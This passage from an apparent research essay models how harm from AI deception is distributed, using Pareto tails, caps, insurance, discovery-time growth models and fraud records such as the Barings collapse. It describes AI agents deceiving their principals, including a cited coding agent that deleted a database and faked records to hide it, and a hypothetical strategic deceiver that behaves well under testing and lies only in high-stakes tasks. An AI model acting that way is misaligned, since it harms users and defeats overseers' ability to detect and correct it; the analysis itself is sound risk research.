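The limit on α is 1.11 for 1,000 events and 1.05 for a million. Setting n = 100 defines "extreme" more loosely, as the worst 1% of events, and gives the same limit of 1.18 found earlier for premise 2. If α is 1 or below and nothing caps severity, premise 4 holds for a deployment of any size.

The condition assumes that the additional use has the same mix of severities as existing use and causes separate events. As in the earlier examples, growth can break the first assumption by bringing in more dangerous work, and the second by letting one shared fault reach more users.

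Some people care less about the total than about the chance of a single catastrophe. As long as that chance is small, it grows in proportion to use under any distribution, but it starts out larger when the tail is heavy. For example, with a mean severity of $3,000, the chance that at least one of 1,000 events exceeds $1 million is practically zero for an exponential distribution and 3.1% for the Pareto distribution in the first table. Doubling the use raises the Pareto chance to about 6% and leaves the exponential chance practically zero.

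### Capping the harm or lowering the rate

A developer can also reduce harm by limiting how bad one event can get, for example with a ceiling on what an agent can spend. Let c be the cap, measured in multiples of the smallest harm. An event that would have done more harm than c now does exactly c. For Pareto severities, the mean harm per event becomes

E[min(X, c)] = (α − c^(1−α))/(α − 1)

When α is above 1, the mean without a cap is α/(α − 1), so the cap removes a share c^(1−α)/α of the expected harm. When α is below 1, the uncapped mean is infinite, so the table compares a tight cap with a loose one.

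| α | Change in the cap | Mean harm per event, in multiples of the smallest | Reduction from the cap | Reduction from halving the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None to 1,000 | 3.00 to 2.94 | 2% | 50% |
| 1.1 | None to 1,000 | 11.0 to 6.0 | 46% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1 million to 1,000 | 75 to 16 | 79% | 50% |

At α = 1.1, the cap affects only about one event in 2,000, yet it reduces total harm nearly as much as preventing half of all events. A cap of about 395 times the smallest harm would match halving the rate. At α = 1.5, the cap would have to be 1.8 times the smallest harm, which would stop the agent from doing almost anything of consequence. Whether to work on the rate or the cap therefore depends heavily on the tail index α, which may be hard to estimate.

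A cap can be worth having even when it barely changes the expected total. At α = 1.5, with a minimum severity of $1,000 and 1,000 events a year, a cap of $1 million per event lowers expected harm by only 2%, but it removes the 3.1% yearly chance of a single loss above that amount. Halving the deception rate would only halve that chance. A company that couldn't survive such a loss might reasonably choose the cap.

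A cap also ends the faster-than-proportional growth in total harm seen when α is below 1. After about c^α events, the typical worst event reaches the cap, and total harm then grows roughly in proportion to use. At α = 0.7, this takes about 126 events with a cap of 1,000, and about 16,000 with a cap of a million. The size of the world economy also caps harm, but if the smallest harm is $10 and the largest possible is $100 trillion, that limit would matter only after more than a billion events.

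Caps also block some valuable work, because the permissions that allow severe harm often allow that work too. Suppose the $1 million cap stops 200 legitimate tasks a year, each worth $2,000 to the company, for a loss of $400,000. With 1,000 harmful events a year, the cap prevents about $5 million of expected harm at α = 1.1 but only about $63,000 at α = 1.5. The cap is therefore worth its cost at α = 1.1, but not at α = 1.5 unless the company puts a high value on avoiding ruin.

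Blocking every high-stakes action could be even worse value. If the agent's usefulness is spread across small and large tasks the same way its harm is, blocking removes the same share of both. At α = 1.1 and a limit of 1,000, that share is 50%, so running the agent half as often would work just as well for the company. A better limit lets most of the valuable work through. If a person could review each of the 200 large tasks for $100, the yearly cost would fall to $20,000 and the cap would be worth having at either value of α, provided the agent couldn't also deceive the reviewer.

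### Infinite expected harm

When α is 1 or below and severity has no cap, the expected total harm is infinite for any deployment, however rarely its agents deceive. Halving the deception rate is still an improvement, because it halves the expected number of events above any given severity. But the expected total stays infinite, so a company can't use it to decide how much the improvement is worth.

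Climate economists have argued over a similar problem. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) considers a case where the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, but people must estimate its standard deviation from a finite record. Under a standard assumption about what people know beforehand, accounting for that uncertainty turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, whose tails fall only as a power. The value of one more unit of consumption rises exponentially as log consumption falls. This value grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite.

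Weitzman makes the result finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, which he links to how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. Under his "dismal theorem", as this amount grows without limit, so does the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption, for any finite number of observations. He argues that setting a minimum doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on a number that nobody can justify precisely.

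The same mathematics applies to lognormal harm. The true distribution has a finite mean, but a developer who has to estimate σ from past events using Weitzman's assumptions will calculate an infinite expected severity no matter how long the record is, because the predicted logarithm of severity follows a Student-t distribution.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions exclude many uncertain situations. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) shows in a simplified model that a fat tail makes the expected value of extra consumption infinite only if people's aversion to risk, measured on a standard scale, exceeds the tail index by more than 1. He estimated a tail index of about 4.2 for large falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, and 2.4 for the most extreme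 falls. With an index of 3, risk aversion would have to be above 4, which he considers higher than people normally show. He also objects that the theorem's assumptions imply that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman responded to the first version of this criticism by saying that his point didn't depend on the specific mathematics. Nordhaus's own climate model used the kind of utility function that Nordhaus was criticising, so Weitzman thought the objection showed how fragile the standard results were. *Testing the dismal theorem* later estimated tail indices for the social cost of carbon and found that one of three climate models supported the theorem at low discount rates, while the other two didn't support it. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate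 Change* (2011), Nordhaus concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

Nordhaus suggests repeating the analysis with more and more extreme events included to see whether the answer converges. For AI deception, this means raising the assumed cap on harm from 1,000 to a million and then to a billion times the smallest harm. At α = 1.5, mean harm stays close to 3. At α = 1.1, it rises from 6.0 to 8.5 to 9.7, approaching a limit of 11. Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance, meaning that the tail matters but the answer converges. At α = 0.8, mean harm rises from 16 to 75 to 311 and does not converge, which he calls strong tail dominance.

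When the estimate of total harm never settles on a value, an analyst who assumes that no lie could cost more than $1 million is determining the result by that assumption. If a payment system can't release more than $1 million, that enforced limit gives the analyst real knowledge about the worst case, at least for direct financial losses. Weitzman accepts that his problem disappears when strong prior knowledge limits the total damage.

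### Why insurers' pooling fails

Insurance normally works because the average of many independent losses is more predictable than any one of them. To see how a heavy tail changes this, suppose two companies face independent Pareto losses and agree to split both equally. A company's share exceeds some large amount t when the two losses add up to more than 2t, and by the single big jump principle this usually means that one loss alone exceeds 2t. There are two losses that could do so, and each is 2^α times less likely to exceed 2t than t. Compared with keeping its own loss, the company's chance of paying more than t changes by a factor of

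2^(1−α)

Sharing makes a large payment less likely at α = 1.5, where the factor is 0.71, and more likely at α = 0.7, where it is 1.23.

*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves a stronger result for independent Pareto losses with the same infinite-mean distribution. A weighted average of them is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given threshold. This couldn't happen with a finite mean, because the average and the single loss would then have the same expected value. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) concludes that someone who must take on a fixed amount of such risk should hold a single loss rather than diversify. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) traces an early version of the idea to work by Fama in 1965.

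Pooling losses can be nearly useless even when their mean is finite. When α is between 1 and 2, the typical gap between the average of n losses and its expected value shrinks in proportion to n^(1/α − 1). To reduce that gap to a tenth, an insurer needs 100 times as many policies if the variance is finite, 1,000 times as many if α = 1.5, and 100 billion times as many if α = 1.1.

Insurers limit their exposure by capping the payment per event at a policy limit c. The expected payment is then E[min(X, c)], the same formula as before, and a large enough pool makes the average payment predictable again. But higher limits quickly become expensive. At α = 0.8, raising the limit from 1,000 times the smallest harm to a million times makes the expected payment 4.7 times as large, before the insurer adds anything for the capital it must hold. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden show in *Nondiversification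 traps in catastrophe insurance markets* that heavy-tailed losses combined with limited liability can lead insurers to offer no catastrophe cover, even when the market has enough capital to share the risk fully if they all took part. They suggest that a central agency could help coordinate insurers.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion, and almost none for larger losses, which they call societal-scale. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update disabled computers around the world, falls below that line, with US losses in the tens of billions. Trout and colleagues put US losses from the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion and from COVID-19 at about $20 trillion. The line is based on the size of such losses and the fact that many policies would incur them together, not on a change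 in the severity distribution at $50 billion.

For losses above the line, they suggest US nuclear insurance as a possible model. Private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is the backstop for the rest. Each private layer is insurable because it has a cap, but the cap limits only what the insurers owe, not the harm itself. If an AI deception caused $200 billion of damage, victims or taxpayers would bear most of it.

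## Why concealment could produce very large harms, and what limits them

The calculations so far take the tail index α as given, so they don't support premise 1, that the severity of AI deceptions has a heavy tail. The theoretical case for this premise rests on several ways one deception could do thousands of times more harm than another, though other factors limit each of them.

### Harm as a product of several factors

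The harm from a deception depends on how much each affected person has at stake, how many people it reaches, how long it stays hidden and what share of the damage is irreversible. The product of many independent factors is roughly lognormal, so if these factors multiply, severity should be roughly lognormal too. The fit would be loose, because there are only four factors.

When the factors are independent, the σ² of their product is the sum of their σ² values. Four equally variable factors would each need a σ of about 1.2 for the product to reach 2.33, the level above which the worst 1% of events cause more than half of the harm. At that σ, a factor is more than about three times its median in one event out of six, which isn't unusual variation.

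Turn lengths in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, hint at how much such a factor can vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A lognormal distribution fitted to those two figures has a σ of about 1.3. The comparison is rough, because a turn is the time an agent works before it stops, not the time a lie stays hidden.

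The factors probably aren't independent. Chen, Fang and colleagues argue in *AI Deception* that harms can grow from single users to organisations and society while detection becomes harder, which would make reach and time undetected rise together. If each of the four factors has a σ of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, the product's σ is 2.8 and the worst 1% of events cause about 67% of the expected harm. With no correlation, σ is 2 and the share is about 37%. With a correlation of −0.2, which might happen if people watched high-stakes work more closely, σ is 1.3 and the share is about 14%.

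Some factors also have upper limits. The irreversible share can't exceed 100%, so multiplying by it can't increase the harm, and no deception can reach more people than exist. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) presents a framework for classifying research on deceptive AI that doesn't multiply factors. It rates severity, reversibility, scale and two other dimensions separately, and the worst rating determines the class. That may suit a cautious classification, but it would put a trivial, quickly corrected lie told to a whole society in the top class.

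### Harm that grows until someone finds it

Time undetected can have a much stronger effect if the harm feeds on itself. Suppose a hidden harm starts at size 1 and grows as e^(gt), where t is the time since it began and g is its growth rate. Suppose also that someone is equally likely to discover and stop it in every short interval, at a rate of δ per unit of time. The chance that it stays hidden beyond time t is e^(−δt). It reaches severity x at time (ln x)/g, so

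P(X > x) = e^(−δ(ln x)/g) = x^(−δ/g)

This is a Pareto tail with α = δ/g. Newman credits the argument to Reed and Hughes, who suggested that variations on it may explain the sizes of cities, incomes and biological groups.

For example, a harm that doubles every week has g = ln 2, or about 0.69 per week. If discovery takes two weeks on average, δ is 0.5 per week and α is about 0.72; if it takes one week, δ is 1 and α is about 1.44. With the slower discovery, 61% of the hidden harms survive each week and each survivor doubles, so the total harm they could add grows by about 21% a week. With the faster discovery, only 37% survive, and that total shrinks by 26% a week. The chance that a harm reaches 1,000 times its starting size is about one in 150 with the slower discovery and one in 21,000 with the faster.

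Halving the time to discovery therefore changes the mean severity from infinite to finite. At α = 1.44, the worst 1% of events cause about 24% of the expected total. Their share exceeds half only if discovery takes longer than about 8.6 days on average.

The same result has a simpler form:

α = doubling time / median time to discovery

The mean is infinite whenever a harm typically doubles before anyone finds it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the median time to discover a computer break-in at 14 days in 2025, up from 11. If deceptions typically stayed hidden that long, α would be below 1 for those whose harm doubled in less than 14 days.

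AI developers can check much faster than that. IT Brief UK describes an OpenAI system that reviews the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes of a session ending and sends suspicious cases to people. But fast review of most cases doesn't necessarily raise α. Suppose such a system catches 99% of deceptions almost immediately, while the other 1% double in size every week and take two weeks on average to find. The chance of growth to 1,000 times the starting size falls from one in 150 to one in 15,000, but α is still 0.72. *On the Emergence of a Power Law* (2020), which uses this kind of model to explain COVID-19 case counts, shows that the tail depends on how quickly the chance of very long durations falls, not on what happens early.

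Growth that fluctuates makes the tail heavier, a case that *Determination of Pareto exponents in economic models driven by Markov multiplicative processes* (2017) examines in general. If the logarithm of the harm follows a random walk with average growth g and standard deviation s per week, α is the positive solution of

s²α²/2 + gα = δ

With weekly doubling on average, discovery after one week and s = 0.5, α falls from 1.44 to 1.19.

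A deadline for discovery limits the harm. If an audit 13 weeks after the first lie is certain to expose the deception, a harm that doubles weekly can't exceed 8,192 times its starting size. If discovery would take two weeks on average without the audit, the mean harm is about 42 times the starting size. Holding the audit at four weeks instead lowers the mean to about 5 times. These limits don't hold if the agent can deceive the auditor too. Real audits usually fall on fixed dates, so the time left depends on when the deception began. *Deformation of power law in the double Pareto distribution* (2024) finds that the power law is distorted when every length of time up to a limit is equally likely.

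### When growth and discovery don't produce a Pareto tail

Exponential growth requires the existing harm to create more harm. That can happen when someone keeps raising the stakes to win back a hidden loss, as a trader did at Barings bank, or when people copy a false figure into reports that feed other reports. Hidden instructions can also spread from one AI agent to another, which Trout and colleagues list as a possible source of correlated losses, though such attacks have so far appeared only in research demonstrations. In many deceptions, the existing harm doesn't create more. For example, an agent that falsely claims to have done a daily check adds roughly the same risk every day.

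The chance of discovery may also rise as the harm grows, because larger losses are easier to notice. The table shows how these changes affect the tail.

| Growth of the hidden harm | Chance of discovery | Resulting tail |
|---|---|---|
| By the same amount each day | Constant | Exponential, so thin |
| As the square of time | Constant | Weibull with k = 1/2, heavy but lighter than Pareto |
| Doubles at regular intervals | Constant | Pareto, α = δ/g |
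| Doubles at regular intervals | Rises with the square root of the harm | Similar to Weibull with k = 1/2 |
| Doubles at regular intervals | Rises in proportion to the harm | Exponential, so thin |

Cancer researchers use the last of these models. Gasparini and Humphreys (2022), in *Estimating latent, dynamic processes of breast cancer tumour growth*, assume that tumours grow exponentially and that the rate at which symptoms reveal them is proportional to their size. If all tumours grew at the same rate, their sizes at detection would have a thin tail. But the model lets growth rates vary between patients without an upper limit, which produces a Pareto-type tail because some tumours become very large before they are detected. An AI agent that can empty an account in seconds poses the same difficulty, because scrutiny that rises with the losses is of little use if the losses are complete before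 anyone looks.

The model can be tested on records of forest fires, which firefighters stop much as discovery stops deception. Reed and McKelvey, in *Power-law behaviour and parametric models for the size-distribution of forest fires*, show that fire sizes follow a power law if the ratio of the extinguishing rate to the growth rate is constant. The ratio did not appear to be constant in their data from six North American regions, and a model with four parameters fitted better. Cumming (1999), in *Parametric models of the fire-size distribution*, found that Alberta fires larger than 2.5 hectares fitted a Pareto distribution by standard tests. But simulations from that distribution predicted far too many large fires, so Cumming proposed a version with a maximum size. A formula that fits most AI incidents could likewise predict too many of the most harmful ones.

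### What deception adds to honest error

An AI agent can do great damage by mistake, and the damage may grow just as fast as if the agent had lied. Deception might also delay discovery. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a working database against instructions and then faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. The deletion did the initial damage, but the fake records could have kept people from repairing it. In the growth model, a lie that doubles the average time to discovery halves α.

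Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013), in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, examined 2,047 retractions and found that journals took an average of 46.8 months to retract papers for misconduct and 26.0 months for error. If the same ratio applied to hidden harms that grow at equal speed, an α of 1.44 for errors would become 0.80 for deceptions. Journals also took 26.0 months to retract plagiarised papers, which suggests that the delay comes from concealment rather than dishonesty itself. Anyone who finds the original can expose a plagiarised paper, while fabricated data may leave nothing to compare.

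Later studies disagree about the size and even the direction of the delay. In *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors*, the median was 849 days for misconduct and 212 for error, but the error group had only 15 papers. *Retractions in Rheumatology* reports a smaller gap, 18 months against 13. In *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024*, misconduct cases took 1.42 years on average and honest errors 2.33, largely because journals retracted many recent papers together in 2023. The time to retraction also includes the investigation, and Steen and colleagues note that misconduct may take longer to prove. On the other hand, these records leave out frauds that were never discovered.

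Auditors expect a delay too, though with less confidence than before. In an earlier UK standard, the audit regulator (the FRC) said that the risk of missing fraud is higher than the risk of missing error, because fraud may involve forgery, collusion and other schemes to hide it. The FRC later changed "is higher" to "may be higher" and limited the reason to cases involving such schemes.

The difference could be smaller for AI agents than for people, because agents' honest errors are often hard to see too. Trout and colleagues point out that a failing agent may keep running normally while producing plausible but wrong results. The difference should be largest when a system resists correction. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) argues that harms from hallucination grow in proportion to use and that people can correct them one by one, whereas harms from strategic deception could grow faster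 than capability and resist correction. This is a reason to expect a heavier tail from strategic deception, but the paper doesn't measure the tail.

### The stakes of the work given to AI

Severity could be heavy-tailed even if every deception stayed hidden for the same length of time. If a lie ruins a fixed share of a task's value, severity has the same tail index as task value. For example, if a company lets one agent handle both $20 refunds and $20 million transfers, the same kind of lie could do a million times more harm in a transfer than in a refund.

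Most of what AI agents do now is far from that upper end. Anthropic used Claude to classify almost a million actions that agents took through its public interface. About half were in software engineering, and most were low-risk. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

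These figures describe the bulk of the distribution and don't show what happens in the tail. Suppose lies are equally common among all actions, and a lie about an irreversible action does 1,000 times as much harm as one about a reversible action. The 0.8% of actions that are irreversible would then account for 89% of the expected harm. But many irreversible actions, such as Anthropic's example of sending an email to a customer, are harmless.

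Limited permissions cap the harm, and review can raise the tail index if it catches a larger share of lies when the stakes are higher. Suppose the value of tasks has a tail index of α, and the chance that a harmful lie gets past review is proportional to 1/(stakes)^b. The severity of the lies that get through then has a tail index of α + b. If a tenfold increase in stakes makes a lie a tenth as likely to get through, b is 1, and a tail index of 1.1 becomes 2.1. The worst 1% of events then cause about 9% of the harm instead of 66%.

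It is uncertain whether scrutiny rises this steeply. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* describes an internal review of what actions a proposed agent can take and how far the damage could spread, which should direct more attention to dangerous uses. But Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. Complex tasks may often be high-stakes, though not always. In science, Steen and colleagues found that more prominent journals, measured by citations, retracted fraudulent papers sooner, but prominence explained only about 1% of the variation in the time taken.

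### Deceivers that choose their moment

A strategic deceiver might behave well until the stakes are high enough to make a lie worthwhile. The usual models don't account for this because they treat severities as random draws.

Suppose a company gives an agent a million tasks, with stakes that follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5 and a minimum of $1,000, and each lie costs the full stakes. An agent that lies in 1,000 tasks at random does $3 million of expected harm. An agent that lies only in the 1,000 most valuable tasks does about $300 million, though both agents lie in 0.1% of tasks. An agent that lies only in the ten most valuable tasks still does about $65 million, which is more than 20 times the harm done by the random liar, from a hundredth as many lies.

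But choosing high stakes doesn't always make the tail heavier. The 1,000 lies in the most valuable tasks start at about $100,000, but above that level their tail index is still 1.5. The selective agent does more harm because all its lies are large, not because their sizes are more unequal. The tail index falls only if the chance of lying keeps rising with the stakes. If that chance is proportional to (stakes)^b, severity has an index of α − b, the reverse of the effect of review. Because the chance can't exceed 100%, the original index returns above the stakes at which the agent always lies.

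A strategic deceiver has reason to lie in a high-stakes task only if review is weak enough for the lie to work, and a system that recognises tests could behave well in them and differently afterwards. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* cites several experiments on this pattern, but argues that severe harm from a system that only makes predictions would need many coordinated errors. In one of its examples, a system has 100 safety-critical exchanges with each of 100 users. If the harm required an error in all 10,000 exchanges, and each error independently had a 99% chance of happening, the chance of all of them would be less than one in 10⁴³. A system with a single hidden goal wouldn't make its errors independently, so this protection depends on training that doesn't produce such a goal. An agent that controls a payment system may also need only one lie to cause severe harm.

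### One flaw in many copies

Copies of one AI model can mislead their users at the same time, so together they can tell more lies in a day than a single person could. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a flaw at any of them could cause losses for thousands of insured businesses at once.

Suppose a million deployments each have a 0.1% yearly chance of a deception that costs $10,000. If the deceptions are independent, about 1,000 occur each year and the yearly total stays close to $10 million. Now suppose three providers each serve 27% of the deployments, and a flaw affects either all of a provider's copies or none. If each copy still has a 0.1% chance, the expected total is unchanged. But the three providers' customers lose nothing in most years, and about once in 330 years a single event costs them $2.7 billion.

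In this example, sharing a model concentrates the same total harm in fewer, larger events. Trout and colleagues say such dependence creates "textbook conditions for heavy-tailed loss distributions". But a flaw that always affects every copy produces one very large severity, limited by the size of the provider's customer base. A heavy tail over a wide range would also need flaws of many intermediate sizes, such as those that affect one product, language or kind of task.

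In their account, the spread of a flaw is limited because each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup model from another provider. A shared flaw can also be easier to notice, because many people see it at once. In 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions.

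Switching to another company's model helps less if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although some answers may have leaked into the training data.

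These studies measured mistakes rather than deception, so they don't show that different companies' models would lie in the same situations. They are more directly relevant to detection. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. An AI monitor could miss a false claim for the same reason, leaving the deception undetected for longer.

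Companies may still have good reasons to use the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared algorithm can look best to each decision-maker individually, yet leave society worse off than if they had made independent, less accurate judgments.

### Crossing a threshold

Heavy tails could also arise from systems that change suddenly. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, considers an AI system that stays safe while some parameter z is below a critical value z₀, and jumps to a harmful state above it. Perrier leaves open what z would be in practice, but it might be computing power, the system's autonomy or the intensity of an attack. Perrier argues that the chance of a very large loss is then closely tied to the chance of crossing the threshold, and that the losses have a Pareto-like tail.

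This conclusion holds under either of two different assumptions. One is that the loss becomes infinite as z approaches the threshold from above, as (z − z₀)^(−k) does, and that z has some probability of falling arbitrarily close to it. Then

P(loss > y) ≈ f(z₀) · y^(−1/k)

where f(z₀) is the probability density of z at the threshold. The tail index is 1/k, even if z itself is thin-tailed. Newman describes this general mechanism, in which dividing by a quantity that can be close to zero produces a power law. For AI it would have a strange consequence, because a system that barely crossed the threshold would do more harm than one that went far past it.

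The other assumption is that the loss grows with the distance past the threshold, as (z − z₀)^k. The loss then has a Pareto tail only if z has one. If z has a tail index of a, the loss has an index of a/k.

Perrier's proof combines the two. It first assumes that the distance past the threshold shrinks to zero as the loss grows, then uses a formula in which that distance increases with the loss. The paper's main example, a fold, fits the second assumption, since the system's state changes in proportion to the square root of the distance. If the loss is the square of that state, the loss is proportional to the distance. A normally distributed z would then give a thin tail, despite the sudden loss of stability.

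But a threshold can concentrate harm even without a heavy tail. If every event below the threshold costs $10 and every event above it costs $50 million, as in the earlier example of the concealed backup failure, severity can never exceed $50 million. Premise 1 would be false for that deployment, but a few very bad deceptions could still cause most of the total harm.

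## Severity in fraud, bank losses and cyber incidents

The mechanisms above could make severity heavy-tailed, but testing premise 1 requires records of actual losses. Among human records, those of employees who defraud their employers are the closest parallel to AI deception, because these employees misuse access that an organisation has given them, as a deceptive AI agent would.

### Occupational fraud

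*Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest *Report to the Nations* from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. All but 11% involved concealment. The median loss was $104,000 and the mean was $1,457,000, 14 times as much. A quarter of the frauds cost $22,000 or less, and a quarter cost $600,000 or more.

A lognormal distribution fitted to those quartiles has a σ of about 2.45. It puts 18% of losses above $1 million, close to the 20% that ACFE found. The worst 1% of frauds would cause about 55% of the total loss, since σ is just above 2.33, the value at which they would cause half. The single worst of 2,402 frauds would typically cause about a tenth of the total. On this fit, only the weaker reading of premise 2 is true of occupational fraud.

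But the fit relies on the middle of the distribution, and ACFE's published figures don't show how large the biggest losses were. Before calculating the mean, ACFE lowered the largest 2.5% of losses to the 97.5th percentile, partly so that nobody could identify the cases. Under the lognormal fit, those 2.5% would account for 69% of all losses. Applying the same adjustment to the fitted distribution would lower its mean from $2.1 million to about $970,000. ACFE's adjusted mean is one and a half times that, which suggests that large frauds account for more of the harm than the lognormal fit implies.

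ACFE also asked each examiner for only the largest case they had investigated since January 2024, so the typical fraud is probably smaller than these figures suggest. If losses are Pareto, this selection doesn't change the tail index α, because the largest of k losses is about k times as likely as a single loss to exceed any very high level. If losses are lognormal, choosing the largest narrows the spread, so σ for all frauds could be well above 2.45.

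For false financial statements, which make up 6% of cases, ACFE counted the size of the misstatement as the loss, rather than money taken. The inequality doesn't depend on these cases. Among cases that involved theft or misuse of assets, the mean was still 12 times the median, and the quartiles give a σ of about 2.4.

### Loss and time to detection

Frauds that stayed hidden longer cost more, according to ACFE:

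| Time until detection | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months or less | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | $800,000 |
| More than 60 months | 5% | $1,115,000 |

For every time range up to five years, the median loss divided by the middle of the range is about $8,000 to $15,000 per month. The typical loss therefore grows roughly in proportion to time, whereas the growth model behind the Pareto tail requires it to double at regular intervals. If every fraud grew by the same amount each month and had a constant chance of discovery, losses would have a thin tail.

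This evidence against exponential growth is indirect because the table compares different frauds rather than tracking each one over time. If accelerating frauds are detected sooner, the table would understate how fast a fraud grows when nobody stops it.

The chance of discovery also seems to change as a fraud ages. About 44% of the frauds lasted more than a year and 22% more than two years, so the number still hidden halved in 12 months. Between two and five years, it halved about every 17 months, leaving 5% that lasted more than five years. Frauds that survive the first two years seem to be harder to find, which lengthens the tail of durations.

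Frauds also differ in how quickly they cause losses. ACFE divides the median loss by the median duration and gets $6,300 a month for ordinary employees and $20,700 for owners and executives. Frauds by one person cost $4,600 a month, while those by three or more cost $27,000, although both typically lasted 12 months. The spread in losses comes from differences in speed as well as in time undetected, which is consistent with the argument about multiplied factors. Recovery adds less to the spread, because 56% of the organisations recovered nothing.

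### How the hidden losses at Barings grew

Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed on 26 February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, hid his losses for more than two years. *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the collapse, reproduces yearly loss figures from the official inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). By these figures, the cumulative loss was £23 million at the end of 1993, of which £21 million arose that year, leaving about £2 million from 1992.

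| Date | Hidden loss | Growth since the previous date | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1992 | about £2 million | | |
| End of 1993 | £23 million | about 12 times | 3½ months |
| End of 1994 | £208 million | 9 times | 4 months |
| Collapse in February 1995 | £827 million | 4 times | 4 weeks |

In Hansard (1995), the record of debates in the UK Parliament, the Chancellor of the Exchequer gives the same £827 million and matching round figures for the two earlier years.

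Over the first two years, Leeson's losses grew about as the exponential model predicts. If hidden losses typically doubled every four months and took 12 months (ACFE's median) to discover, α would be about 0.33. But a loss that doubled every four months would grow more than 30,000-fold in five years. In ACFE's table, the median loss for frauds lasting more than five years is only 28 times the median for those caught within six months. Leeson's losses were therefore exceptional in their growth as well as their size.

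Concealment helped Leeson's losses at Barings grow. He was supposed to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, a low-risk business. He also ran the office that processed his trades, which let him change the recorded prices so that a secret account took the losses and the authorised accounts showed profits. In 1994 he reported a profit of £28.5 million but actually lost £185 million. In the first two months of 1995, Barings sent $835 million to Singapore to cover payments on his positions. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) argues that the large, supposedly riskless business he was authorised to run helps explain why his requests for money didn't alarm his managers.

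The yearly figures don't show how unevenly the losses grew. After the Kobe earthquake in January 1995, Japanese shares fell and Leeson bought heavily, which increased his exposure to further falls. Even so, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, at one point in early February he had recovered all his losses since New Year. Most of the final loss came in the last two weeks, and a quarter of the gross loss came on a single day. Daily review might have limited the damage, but it would have detected the worst day's loss only after that day had ended.

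Closing Leeson's positions raised the loss to £927 million, more than twice the group's capital of about £350 million. At the end of 1994, the hidden loss was still smaller than that capital, and discovering it then might have saved the bank.

Barings is well known because its losses became so large. Someone who wins back a hidden £2 million, or whose colleagues catch the loss at that size, seldom becomes famous. The case therefore shows that concealment can make losses grow very quickly, but not how often this happens.

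Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2024), in *Fraud Power Laws*, offer a more general explanation for large frauds. They found that the sizes of detected misstatements in company accounts are heavy-tailed. In their model, a manager who manipulates earnings doesn't know how good the monitor is. Each time the monitor misses the fraud, the manager thinks the monitor is less capable and takes larger risks. The frauds grow steeply, and the sizes of those eventually detected follow a power law.

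*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reports an estimated tail index of 0.65 for these frauds. If that were exact and nothing capped the losses, the largest detected fraud would make up at least 35% of the total on average, however many frauds there were. The stronger reading of premise 2 would then hold, whereas it does not under the lognormal fit to ACFE's cases. The two results may be compatible, because the tail index describes the tail of misstatements, while the lognormal fit describes the middle range of mostly different frauds.

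### Fitted infinite means in bank losses

Banks' operational losses include fraud as well as technical failures. Chen and Wang describe Moscadelli's 2004 analysis of losses collected by the Basel Committee across eight lines of business. The estimated tail indices ranged from 0.7 to 1.2, and six of the eight were below 1, which implies an infinite mean.

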